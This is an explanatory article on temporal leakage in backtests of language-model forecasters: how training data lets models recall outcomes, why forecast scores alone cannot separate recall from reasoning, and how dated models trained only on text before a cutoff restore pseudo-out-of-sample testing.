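# Temporal leakage when language models are tested on past events: telling recall from reasoning

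## What is temporal leakage, and why does it matter for forecasting tests?

Temporal leakage occurs when a forecaster tested on past events has information from after the supposed forecast date, so that a good score partly reflects knowledge of what happened. Finance researchers call this look-ahead bias and have guarded against it in statistical models for decades. It is much harder to prevent with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they can have learned the later information during training.

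### How outcomes get into a model

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers train it on large amounts of text, adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Anthropic (2026) lists public online text, public and private datasets, user data and synthetic data among the sources for Claude Opus 5.5. A further stage, post-training, turns the model into an assistant.

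A model's training cutoff is the date after which no text was added to its training data. It can be close to the model's release date. For example, Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a cutoff of June 2026 for a model released on September 1, 2026. The cutoff a developer states can differ from the date on which the training text actually ends.

Text from before a model's training cutoff includes both news and its aftermath, so the model learns events together with their outcomes. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) shows this with the case of Kodak. On July 28, 2020, the company announced a $765 million US government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares traded up roughly 318%. Gao and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker and the date July 29, 2020. They asked whether the share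 price had gone up or down and allowed "unknown" as an answer. The model put a probability of about 0.9999 on "up". Kodak is an extreme case, since few share price moves get that much coverage. But if this model were given the original headline and forecast the rise correctly, that would be very weak evidence of skill at interpreting corporate news.

### Why evaluators test on the past at all

Testers can avoid leakage by asking about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, then scoring the answers once the outcomes are known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this the gold standard but adds that it can take months or years. Even ForecastBench, a benchmark designed for speed that poses unresolved questions to AI systems, makes a new entrant wait 50 days for a place on its main leaderboard, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's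 *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On longer-term questions, the model may be retired before its answers can be scored. For example, Anthropic promises to keep Claude Fable 5.1 in service only until September 2027, so the model may no longer be available when its forecasts for 2030 can be scored.

A developer who wants to compare ten versions of a system this week runs a backtest, which is a test on past events whose outcomes are known. The developer picks a past date, asks the model to forecast from that date, and has the scores the same afternoon.

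### Three dates on a timeline

Every question in a backtest has an as-of date, the past date from which the model is supposed to forecast, and a resolution date, when the outcome became known. The model should use only information that was public by the as-of date. Whether its training can leak the answer depends on where its training cutoff falls relative to these two dates.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) uses the example of whether a country will enter a recession by the fourth quarter of 2023. A version with a sharper resolution rule is whether US real GDP will fall in that quarter, by the government's first estimate. The answer was very uncertain on December 31, 2022, which serves as the as-of date here. Panelists in the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022) put the chance of a fall in the fourth quarter of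 2023 at 43.5% on average. The answer turned out to be no, because the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product, Fourth Quarter and Year 2023 (Advance Estimate)* (2024), released on January 25, 2024, showed that the economy had grown at an annual rate of 3.3%.

Three real cutoffs fit around these dates. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) gives the cutoffs for the two OpenAI models below.

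| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2021 | Training cutoff of early GPT-4 versions |
| December 31, 2022 | **As-of date** |
| October 2023 | Training cutoff of GPT-4o |
| January 25, 2024 | **Resolution date** |
| June 2026 | Training cutoff of Claude Fable 5.1 |

Early GPT-4 has no leakage here because its training ended fifteen months before the as-of date, though this also means its knowledge was out of date. At the other extreme, Claude Fable 5.1 was trained on more than two years of text written after the answer came out.

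GPT-4o is the difficult case. If its cutoff is accurate, its training data cannot include any report of the outcome, and Zhang and Stadie count such a question as clean. But the model also trained on about nine months of news from after the as-of date of December 31, 2022, during a year in which the economy kept growing. That news cannot supply the answer, but it can push the forecast towards it. An evaluator can fix this by moving the as-of date forward to the cutoff, though this makes the question easier.

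### Recall and reasoning

Both words suggest something going on inside the model, and evaluators need a definition that does not depend on settling what that is. Lopez-Lira and colleagues supply one by way of a counterfactual. Suppose the developer had run the same training procedure on only the text that existed at the as-of date $t$. Call the resulting parameters $\theta_t$ and those of the real model $\theta$. Give both models the same question $Q_t$, and let $S(y; Q_t)$ be the score a model assigns to each possible answer $y$. The answer the evaluator wants is

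$$Y_t^{\star} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{y}\, S_{\theta_t}(y; Q_t),$$

the highest-scoring answer of the model that never trained on the later text. The answer the evaluator gets is

$$Y_{\mathrm{LLM}} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{y}\, S_{\theta}(y; Q_t).$$

If they differ, information from after $t$ has changed the answer.

Reasoning here means forecasting as the earlier twin would have. Recall means basing a forecast on outcome information from training that the twin would have lacked. A model that relies on the historical frequency of recessions is reasoning, even though it is using its memory, because the twin would have had the same facts. A careful argument about interest rates and consumer spending counts as recall if the model took its conclusion from the GDP release and produced the argument afterward.

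Lopez-Lira and colleagues illustrate the difference with a 2007 newspaper article about housing. Asked for its tone, the twin might well answer "optimistic", while a model whose training covers the 2008 crash might answer "negative". The article is a legitimate input, and the contamination is in the second model. Inspecting the data therefore won't expose the problem, whereas it can expose an ordinary look-ahead error, such as fourth-quarter data in a third-quarter regression.

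The twin in this definition almost never exists. The definition also assumes that training is deterministic, so that the missing text explains the whole difference between the two models. Zhang and Stadie point out that a twin old enough to be free of leakage on every question in a backtest would be too outdated to stand in for the model being tested. The counterfactual defines what an evaluator is trying to estimate, but nobody can run the comparison directly, so most practical methods are substitutes for it.

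### Why checks for copied test questions miss it

AI developers already worry about benchmark contamination, which usually means that test questions, often with their answers, have ended up in the training data. Standard checks look for the test items themselves, by searching the training text for overlapping strings or using statistical tests of whether a model trained on a given passage.

The GDP question could pass every such check and still leak. Zhang and Stadie describe the mechanism as a common cause. The state of the American economy in late 2023 determined the official growth figure and also shaped a large amount of text written then and later. The Bureau of Economic Analysis attributed part of that quarter's growth to spending on restaurants, hotels and health care, so a restaurant chain's cheerful report to shareholders in February 2024 would be weak evidence of the answer even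 if it didn't mention GDP. Deleting the question from the training data would not remove this evidence.

Training data can also overlap with the test without leakage. If someone posted the GDP question on a forecasting site in December 2022, along with the odds at the time, a model may legitimately have trained on that page. Leakage depends on when the information became public, not on whether the wording matches the test.

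Models very likely retain such figures. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for past values of US GDP growth, giving it only the name of the series and the date, its answers were off by an average of 0.15 percentage points for quarters before its cutoff and 0.95 points for quarters after it. The later sample is small, but a model with no memory of the numbers would be unlikely to do so much better on the earlier quarters.

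### What leakage does to a score

Most forecasting tests in this field use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier} = (p - y)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question. The professionals' 43.5% forecast on the GDP question scores $(0.435 - 0)^2 = 0.189$. Fox Business' *Is the US economy headed for a recession in 2023?* (2022) reports that economists in a December 2022 Bloomberg poll put the chance of a 2023 recession at 70%. A model that gave the same probability on the GDP question would have scored worse, at 0.49.

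Suppose a model with a 2026 cutoff answers 1%. Its Brier score is 0.0001, which looks like excellent forecasting. If an otherwise identical model with a 2022 cutoff would have agreed with the professionals, nearly all of the 0.189 improvement is inflation, the part of a backtest score that is due to temporal leakage.

This is a large difference, because serious forecasters' scores differ by only hundredths of a point. In late 2025, the best AI systems on ForecastBench trailed superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, by 0.017 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* equates that gap to about a year of AI progress. Ten recalled answers like the one above, in a backtest of 100 questions, would improve the average score by 0.019, which is more than the gap. The comparison is rough because ForecastBench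 adjusts its scores for difficulty.

An experiment with a planted leak shows that effects of this size can occur. Zhang and Stadie further trained two copies of an open model on news-style documents about forecasting questions. The documents were the same, except that only one copy's included the outcomes. That copy's Brier score improved by roughly 0.01 on questions with one such document, by 0.063 on questions with 64, and not at all on questions with none. These figures may not apply to ordinary training, because this was extra training of a finished model, on questions where it had started out uncertain.

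Outside a controlled experiment, there is no second copy of the model to compare against, and a good score can have causes other than leakage. Training text covers the recent past more densely than the distant past, and a model's knowledge becomes outdated after its cutoff. The model may therefore do better on questions close to the cutoff without recalling any outcomes. This effect is called recency, and Zhang and Stadie prove that it cannot be distinguished from leakage using forecasts and outcomes alone.

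### Three ways in

Leakage through training is unique to language models and is the hardest kind to prevent. Answers can also leak through retrieval, because a model that searches the web during the test may find a page that has an early date but was updated after the event. The choice of questions can also give answers away, as when an evaluator in 2025 reuses a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. Paleka and colleagues note that she would have turned 100 only in 2026, so if the question had already resolved in 2025, the answer had to be "no".

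### Who has to worry about it

Finance researchers face this problem whenever they backtest a trading signal that a language model extracts from news or company reports. In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 studies of trading systems built on language models and found that only 50 reported splitting their data chronologically. Even a chronological split is not enough, because it doesn't change what the model was trained on.

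Temporal leakage matters to builders of forecasting benchmarks because it can undermine claims that AI systems forecast as well as humans. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, found that papers announcing AI systems as good as superforecasters had relied on backtests, and that none had ruled out leakage rigorously enough. Results on live questions have since come much closer to supporting those claims. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, though the human forecasts date from 2024 and the comparison rests on extrapolation. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that a team of ten Metaculus professionals beat the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question on that tournament's own scale, a difference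 well within chance. These results show that the skill is real, but they don't validate the earlier backtests, which would have looked just as good if much of the apparent skill had been memory.

Some evaluators want to know whether to trust a model's judgement on a question that is still open. The model can't recall an outcome that hasn't happened yet, so any part of its backtest score that came from recall is no evidence of how well it will forecast. An evaluator who picks the model with the best backtest score may just be picking the one with the latest training cutoff.

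## Can forecast scores alone separate recall from reasoning?

Forecast scores alone cannot separate recall from reasoning. Two groups of researchers have proved this, and both proofs rely on the lack of a comparison model, which would be the same model with its training stopped at the as-of date. A backtest gives the evaluator forecasts, outcomes and dates, and those records would look the same whether the comparison model forecast well or badly.

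### One answer, many possible twins

In econometrics, a quantity is "identified" if unlimited data on everything observable would determine its value. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that the real model's answers do not identify the quantity they want, the twin's answer $Y_t^{\star}$.

The proof is by construction. Suppose the model is asked whether US GDP would fall in the fourth quarter of 2023 and answers "no". In one possible world, the twin would also have answered "no". In another, the twin had only the gloomy forecasts of 2022 as evidence and would have answered "yes". The real model has the same parameters and gives the same answer in both worlds, so the evaluator's records are identical. The same construction works for any answer the twin might have given, so the evaluator can't rule out any of them.

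More prompts do not help, even if the evaluator chooses each one based on the earlier replies, because the construction applies to every reply. Training meant to make the model forget does not help either, because a model that has lost the information can give the same replies as one that has merely stopped outputting it.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also reject mistakes as evidence that a model isn't relying on recall. A model that knows the outcome can still get it wrong, because it can use what it has learned about past beliefs to imitate a forecaster of the period. If it puts the chance of a 2023 recession at 70%, it may be reasoning from the evidence of December 2022 or repeating what economists thought that month.

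The result is this strong because the proof assumes almost nothing. It requires only that, for each possible answer, some setting of the parameters would produce it, and it allows the twin to differ from the real model in any way. Most evaluators would accept some link between the two models, and anyone who assumes that the models agree on most questions does learn something from each answer. The proof is compatible with such assumptions, but it shows that the model's answers cannot justify them.

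### Tasks that hindsight changes

Some uses of a language model on old text don't have this problem. Lopez-Lira and colleagues call a task future-variant if the twin and the real model would answer it differently, and future-invariant if they would answer it the same way. Rating the mood of the 2007 housing article is future-variant. Copying out its names, dates and reported figures is probably future-invariant, and so is counting its words.

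Nobody can apply this definition directly without the twin, so as a rule of thumb they suggest asking whether a human analyst would answer differently after learning what happened next. The rule catches some tasks that look like plain extraction, such as their example of listing all the risks mentioned in a 2007 earnings call. What counts as a risk is a matter of judgement, and a model trained on text about the 2008 crash may pick out the concerns that later proved justified. Deciding which information is "relevant", or which documents resemble each other, has the same weakness.

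Whether a question is future-invariant also depends on the form of the answer. On the GDP question, a twin that agreed with the professional forecasters' 43.5% would answer "no" if it had to choose, and so would a model that had read the official figure, so the question is future-invariant as a yes-or-no task. If the evaluator asks for a probability, the model that has read the figure can give a much lower one than the twin and get a better Brier score. Forecasting tests usually ask for probabilities, so knowing the outcome can inflate the score even on a question where it would not change a yes-or-no answer.

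### Skill, recency and leakage in one number

Zhang and Stadie look at average scores instead of single answers. They divide a backtest score into skill, which the evaluator wants to measure, recency and leakage. Their starting point is the honest loss, the Brier score the real model would get if it used only legitimate information. Then

$$\text{observed loss} = \text{honest loss} - \text{leakage}.$$

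The two assumptions about leakage are that it is zero on questions that resolve after the training cutoff, and that it never makes the average score worse on questions that resolve before it. The honest loss, meaning the loss without leakage, may rise or fall with a question's distance from the cutoff. This variation is called recency.

Suppose a model's Brier score averages 0.10 on questions from before its cutoff. If leakage had no effect, the model would have averaged 0.10 without it. If leakage lowered the average by 0.90, the model would have averaged 1 without it, the worst possible score. The observed average is equally consistent with every value between these two. Another 100,000 questions would measure the average more precisely, but they would not show how much leakage had lowered it.

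The top of that range is implausible because it describes a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong. A more realistic limit is 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. With that limit, the inflation could be anything from 0 to 0.15. The upper end is still almost nine times the 0.017-point gap between the best AI systems and superforecasters in late 2025.

After the cutoff there is no leakage, so the evaluator can observe the honest loss directly. The standard contamination check therefore compares scores before and after the cutoff and treats a drop as evidence of leakage. The invented figures below show why the check fails.

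| Brier score before cutoff | Brier score after cutoff | Explanation without leakage | Explanation with leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.20 | The model knew more about the earlier period | Honest loss was 0.20 throughout, and leakage took 0.05 off the earlier score |
| 0.18 | 0.18 | Honest loss was 0.18 throughout | Honest loss was 0.23 before the cutoff, and leakage hid the difference |

Real models do show gradual changes of this kind. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, generated 31,510 forecasting questions from daily news between 2020 and 2024. Accuracy fell over those years by about 22% on true-or-false questions and 11% on multiple-choice ones. The decline was smooth, began before the models' cutoffs, and persisted when the models could consult recent news articles. Dai and colleagues attributed the decline to outdated training data. But leakage could explain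 part of the decline before the cutoff, because the web has had more time to accumulate text about older events. How much each contributes cannot be determined from accuracy figures alone.

### A drop without leakage

Zhang and Stadie checked whether models can fail the standard test on questions whose outcomes they never saw. They scored GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax-M3 only on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff. For each question, they calculated how much better the model's Brier score was than that of the crowd, meaning the forecast on a prediction market or forecasting platform at the time. They then split each model's questions at the middle date and compared the two halves.

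Four of the five models did significantly better on the older half of the questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 points. An auditor would normally take this as a sign of leakage. The largest gap is about the size of the improvement that 64 planted documents per question produced in the experiment with a deliberate leak. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of 0.017, which could easily be due to chance.

MiniMax-M3 also had the latest cutoff, so its questions covered only March to July 2026. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to those months, every gap fell to 0.017 or less and none was significant. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008. The original gaps therefore seem to reflect the length of the period the questions covered rather than differences between the models.

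Zhang and Stadie also take this as support for the documented cutoffs, but the support is weak. If GPT-5.5's training had run into February 2026, starting the test in March would also have shrunk the gap, by removing the affected questions. The shorter test is also imprecise, with a 95% interval for GPT-5.5 from −0.034 to +0.049. Recency is still the simpler explanation, because late training data could explain all four gaps only if three developers had misstated the cutoffs of four models.

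### Leakage without a drop

It is also a mistake to conclude from steady scores that a backtest is free of leakage. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models whether 675 late-stage cancer trials would be completed. The models were scored by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen completed trial above a randomly chosen stopped one (0.5 is guessing). When the prompt left out an enrolment figure that gave away the outcome, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.915 on trials with results posted by 2022, 0.887 on those from 2023 and 2024, and 0.886 on those from 2025 onward.

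These scores may reflect recall rather than stable skill, and Fezzi concludes that they were "flat for the wrong reason". Every trial had finished collecting data on its main outcome before Claude's cutoff of June 2026, so recall could have helped in all three periods. Given only a description of a trial's design, Claude produced the exact registry number for 66% of the trials in the newest group.

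The wording of the questions can also flatten a profile. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 multi-step problems based on mathematics and physics papers, then gave them to eight models. Accuracy averaged 2.2 percentage points higher on problems from papers published after the models' cutoffs. But when they blanked out words in abstracts from the same kind of papers and asked models to fill them in, accuracy mostly fell after the cutoff, by 3.5 to 5.3 points in one set of three models. So the flat result on the written problems doesn't show that the papers were missing from the training data. It may still mean that having read the papers helped little with those problems, in which case the inflation really was small. The questions were also technical ones rather than forecasts.

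Sample size is a more mundane cause. Researchers often report a large backtest and add a few questions from after the cutoff as a robustness check. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that the standard error of the comparison is then roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the accuracy after the cutoff and $n$ the number of questions there. Suppose accuracy is really 70% before the cutoff and 60% after it, and there are 50 later questions. The standard error is about 7 percentage points, and a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the drop only about 42% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 150 questions. Their own monthly economic series contain just 17 observations after GPT-4o's cutoff, and they treat those results as descriptive.

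### What a partial memory is worth

A model need not remember an outcome clearly for its score to improve a lot. Zhang and Stadie model leakage as a pull on the honest forecast towards the outcome $Y$:

$$P = (1-w)\,P_{\text{honest}} + w\,Y.$$

They call this convex pull, because the result is a weighted average of the two. The weight $w$ is 0 if leaked information has no effect and 1 if the model simply gives the outcome. Subtracting $Y$ from both sides gives

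$$P - Y = (1-w)(P_{\text{honest}} - Y).$$

The pull shrinks the error by a factor of $1-w$, so it shrinks the squared error by $(1-w)^2$. If $b_0 = (P_{\text{honest}} - Y)^2$ is the honest Brier score, the saving is

$$b_0 - (1-w)^2 b_0 = b_0\,w(2-w).$$

If a model would forecast 0.30 without recall and the event happens, its score is $0.70^2 = 0.49$. Putting a weight of $w = 0.5$ on the remembered outcome raises the forecast to 0.65 and lowers the score to $0.35^2 = 0.1225$. That reduction of 0.3675 is 75% of what full memorisation would achieve, and even $w = 0.3$ achieves 51%. Because the score squares the error, the first part of the move towards the true outcome lowers the score the most.

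The other factor, $b_0$, makes leakage matter most on surprises. If the honest forecast was 0.95 and the event happened, full memorisation improves the score by only 0.0025. Fully memorising one surprise of the kind above improves a backtest's total score as much as memorising 196 of these easy questions. An auditor who knows only that a model memorised 5% of the questions can therefore infer little about how much this improved its score.

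The formula doesn't get around the impossibility result. If a model forecasts 0.65 for an event that happened, its honest forecast could have been 0.65 with no leakage, 0.30 with $w = 0.5$, or 0.125 with $w = 0.6$. In the planted-leak experiment, which used a second copy of the model for comparison, the formula fitted most results but overestimated the effect on the hardest questions.

### When later information misleads

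Leaked information can push a forecast away from the outcome, which the convex pull assumption rules out. Suppose a model's training data included months of 2023 commentary predicting a recession but ended before the GDP figure came out. If that commentary raised the forecast from the professionals' 43.5% to 52.2% ($w = -0.2$), the Brier score would worsen from 0.189 to 0.272.

If leakage sometimes makes forecasts worse, an estimate of inflation gives only the net effect, help minus harm. An estimate of zero could mean that there was no leakage or that the help and harm cancelled out. The range of possible inflation also widens, because the loss without leakage could be lower than the observed loss. A backtest score of 0.10 would then be compatible with any inflation from −0.10 to 0.90.

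Zhang and Stadie's planted leak also had a harmful side effect. Of the outcomes in the planted documents, 83% were "no", and the copy trained on them lowered its probability of "yes" by about nine percentage points even on questions with no documents. This barely affected scores on questions from before the artificial cutoff, since few of them resolved "yes". On later questions, 35.5% of which resolved "yes", it worsened the Brier score by 0.028. Leakage had therefore changed scores after the cutoff, where the theory sets its effect to zero. Someone comparing the two periods would have mistaken part of this harm for a gain from memory. Zhang and Stadie suspect that ordinary training data, which is more varied, would produce a weaker effect.

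### Abandon backtests or repair them?

Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that evaluators cannot trust forecasting tests on events from before a model's cutoff. They would instead test on later events or use dated models, which developers train only on text from before a fixed date. They argue that results on later questions, if there are enough to be informative, should be the main result rather than a supplement to the backtest.

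Zhang and Stadie agree that scores alone cannot separate recall from reasoning, but reply that "one external reference restores measurement". To determine the loss a model would have had on events before its cutoff if it had not learned their outcomes, they look for a reference outside the backtest. This could be an accurately known cutoff or a clean control, meaning a second model that cannot have learned the outcomes.

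The two positions are closer than they sound, since later events and dated models are also outside references. The main difference is that Lopez-Lira and colleagues want to recover the twin's answer to each question, whereas Zhang and Stadie want the average score inflation across many questions. A good control can provide that average without showing which individual forecasts relied on recall. The average may be enough for someone building a benchmark, but it won't tell a finance researcher whether a model's reading of one 2007 article is free of hindsight.

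Fezzi's study shows how comparing two models can help separate recall from reasoning. On 136 further cancer trials, whose status became final after GPT-5.5's cutoff, GPT-5.5's AUC was 0.647, down from 0.844 on the main set. Either it could no longer rely on memory or these trials were harder to predict. Claude has a later cutoff and could have seen the outcomes of 93 of them. If recall explained Claude's lead over GPT-5.5, the lead should have been largest on those 93 trials. Instead, the lead was only 0.01 on those trials, compared with 0.24 on the 43 whose outcomes neither model could have seen. This counts against recall as the source of Claude's lead, though the larger figure is uncertain because only nine of the 43 trials were stopped. The comparison also doesn't show how much recall helped both models on the main set.

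Gao and colleagues use a method that needs no later events. They treat each forecast as an expectation formed without memory of the outcome, plus a contribution from memory, and use a separate prompt to measure how well the model remembers each case. This is consistent with the impossibility results, because the extra prompt supplies information that the scores do not contain. The method also has a limit that Lopez-Lira and colleagues identify in all such tests. Although a recalled outcome proves that the model has the information, a failure to recall it does not prove that the model lacks it, since a different prompt might have brought it out.

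## What does pseudo-out-of-sample testing require of a language model?

A pseudo-out-of-sample test requires a separate language model for each as-of date, trained only on text that existed by then. Economists developed the design for small statistical models, which a computer can refit in seconds. Refitting a language model takes thousands of hours of processor time, so most evaluators don't do it. The few research groups that have done so built models with little or no knowledge from after their cutoffs, but these models are much weaker than the ones evaluators usually want to test.

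### The design

Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe pseudo-out-of-sample forecasts as a simulation of the forecasts someone could have made in real time. Suppose an economist wants to know whether interest rates help predict GDP growth. The economist picks a past date, fits a model to the data available then, records its forecast, moves forward a quarter and repeats. The model fitted at date $t$, and its forecast for $h$ quarters later, are

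$$\hat f_t = \operatorname*{argmin}_{f} \sum_{s=a}^{t-h} L\big(y_{s+h},\, f(x_s)\big), \qquad \hat y_{t+h} = \hat f_t(x_t).$$

Here $x_s$ stands for interest rates at date $s$, $y_{s+h}$ for growth $h$ quarters later, and $L$ for the penalty on an error, such as its square.

The economist can choose the starting point $a$. An expanding window keeps it at the beginning of the data, so each new model is fitted to more data. A rolling window moves it forward, so each model is fitted only to, say, the latest 40 quarters, which leaves out older data reflecting relationships that may no longer hold.

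The sum has to stop at $t-h$ because later outcomes were still unknown at date $t$. Publication delays make the limit even earlier. On December 31, 2022, the as-of date of the GDP question, the latest published growth figure was for the third quarter of 2022. The last usable training example for a one-year-ahead forecast therefore pairs that figure with interest rates from September 2021.

Finance researchers use "purging" to mean removing training examples whose outcomes overlap with the test period. Tests that also train on data from after the test period need an embargo, which removes the examples immediately following that period because they may still carry traces of it. Marcos López de Prado's textbook *Advances in Financial Machine Learning* (2018) popularised both terms.

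The inputs must also be the figures available at the time, since statistical agencies revise GDP and many other series after first publishing them. Croushore and Stark (2000), in *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank*, describe a collection of data snapshots, called vintages, made for this purpose. Each contains the data an analyst would have had in the middle of a quarter, and the first is dated November 15, 1965. Clements and Galvão (2018) point out in *Data Revisions and Real-Time Forecasting* that even a single vintage mixes first estimates for the latest periods with older figures that have already been revised.

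### When the analyst already knows the history

The test is "pseudo" out of sample because the economist already knows what happened. An economist who remembers the 2008 crash may choose a predictor that would have signaled it, and refitting the model at each date does not undo that choice.

Economists disagree about whether pseudo-out-of-sample tests are more credible than in-sample tests, which fit and judge a model on the same data. Predictors often pass in-sample tests but fail out-of-sample ones, and many researchers take this as a sign that the in-sample result was spurious. Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, dispute this. They show that both kinds of test are equally reliable when there is nothing to predict, provided that each uses the right critical value, the threshold for calling a result significant. They argue that the results conflict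 because in-sample tests are more likely to detect a real relationship.

Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, makes a similar complaint about the Diebold-Mariano test, a standard test of whether one set of forecasts is more accurate than another. It was meant for comparing forecasts, but researchers mostly use it to compare models on simulated past forecasts. Diebold considers full-sample methods simpler and more compelling for that purpose. *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* supports this view by showing that, in large samples, a common out-of-sample test is equivalent to one built from ordinary Wald statistics, which test whether a model's coefficients are zero. In a blog post about these results, Diebold concluded that out-of-sample model comparison loses power and "delivers no extra benefit", at least in the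 settings studied.

The design does not prevent selective reporting either. In *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, Inoue and Rossi warn that researchers who repeat a test with different window lengths may find a good result only because they searched for one, a problem known as data snooping.

The defence of in-sample tests does not carry over to language models. A critical value adjusts for a model having been fitted to the same data it is judged on, but calculating one requires knowing what those data were and how closely the model could fit them. This is routine for a regression with a few coefficients, but nobody can do it for a model with billions of parameters that was trained on undisclosed text and may have memorised individual outcomes. Evaluators of language models therefore need to test on events later than the training data, even if economists could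 do without that separation.

### The step that a pretrained model breaks

An off-the-shelf model does not meet the fitting requirement, because its developer fitted it at a date $T$ later than $t$. The input can still be correctly dated, as with the 2007 housing article, but the forecast is $\hat f_T(x_t)$ and the design requires $\hat f_t(x_t)$.

Gao and colleagues give the example of Amazon's earnings call on April 30, 2020. A researcher might use the transcript to forecast whether the company's capital spending would rise in the third quarter. But Llama-3.3-70B, given only the company's name and the quarter in the same kind of recall test as for Kodak, put the probability of a rise at about 0.97. Spending did rise, from 5.5% of assets in the second quarter to 9.0% in the third.

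Purging and embargoes can't fix this, because the evaluator can't delete training examples from a finished model. Even a developer who could delete them would need an extremely long embargo, because people write about major events for years. They are still writing about the 2008 crash, whereas the effects of an ordinary day's trading may fade from market data within weeks.

### Building a model for each date

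Dated models, which are trained only on text up to a set cutoff, restore the missing step. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, describes several earlier families. One is TiMaGPT, a set of twelve small English models from 2024 with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022. Its developers trained it on news and on reconstructed Wikipedia revisions, which are the textual equivalent of data vintages.

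Researchers have two main ways to get one model per year. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, trained ChronoGPT on text in date order and saved a copy for each year from 1999 to 2024. This resembles an expanding window and saves computation, because each copy builds on the last. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, instead trained twelve models from scratch, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They trained each 1.3-billion-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens, which took about 2,000 hours on A100 processors.

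Training each model from scratch makes the models easier to compare, because they can all be given the same amount of training, as the twelve DatedGPT models were. In a sequence like ChronoGPT's, later copies have trained on more text, so they may interpret an old headline better even if they don't recall what happened next.

The largest of the finance families was trained on text in date order. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 4 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens and saved a copy for each year from 2013 to 2024. The full run took roughly 28,000 processor-hours.

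Developers also need a reliable date for every document. Kelly and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both used versions of FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Kelly and colleagues call its dates publication dates, while Yan and colleagues explain that they record when a crawler collected each page. A crawl date is safer for preventing leakage, because a page collected in 2015 may date from the 1990s but cannot contain anything from 2016. However, a model trained on pages selected by crawl date may miss text that was already public but not yet crawled.

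Older text is harder to date. For *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931 and used a classifier to filter out anachronistic documents. The model still knew some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such knowledge can come from misdated modern documents, or from old books with introductions or footnotes added later. Levine and colleagues also found that modern software for transcribing scanned pages can insert modern facts.

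### Teaching it to follow instructions

A model pretrained only on text from before a cutoff date also needs post-training limited to that cutoff, because the example answers used in this stage can introduce later knowledge. The three families of finance models handle this differently.

He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, trained ChronoGPT-Instruct on about 425,000 existing examples. They screened the examples with GPT-4.1 and kept only those it rated, with full confidence, as requiring no knowledge from after 1999. They used the same examples for every cutoff year. GPT-3 had written about 67,000 of them, so the method depends on GPT-4.1 detecting any hindsight in the answers.

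Kelly and colleagues also screened existing examples with a modern model, but they asked it whether a fact could become outdated rather than whether it was known at the cutoff. Their instructions count "React 18 introduced concurrent rendering" as timeless, even though version 18 of React, a programming tool, came out in 2022, long after the earliest cutoffs. The filter therefore lets later information through, although a fact like this is unlikely to help anyone predict share prices.

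Yan and colleagues created about 60,000 new examples for each year from documents in that year's training data. DeepSeek-V4-Pro turned the documents into questions and answers, using only words from the source document and a list of connecting words. A script rejected any that used other words. This is the strictest of the three methods. A modern model still chose which documents to use, so some hindsight could enter through the selection, but the facts came from the period.

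### Checking that the cutoff holds

The simplest check for leakage is to ask a dated model about events after its training cutoff. In a test by He and colleagues, every yearly version of ChronoGPT-Instruct had to complete sentences about US presidents and six major events, such as the 2008 financial crisis. When the answer fell within their training period, the models completed 67 of 83 president prompts and 76 of 80 event prompts correctly. They got none right when the answer fell after the cutoff.

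This rules out gross leakage, but the test can miss a lot. All ten versions with cutoffs from 2015 to 2024 failed to name Barack Obama as the president who took office in 2009, although their training text must have mentioned this many times. A few stray documents from after the cutoff would be much harder to detect. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader test, which uses 2,344 historical events to measure its 7.24-billion-parameter model's knowledge of both what it should know and what it should not.

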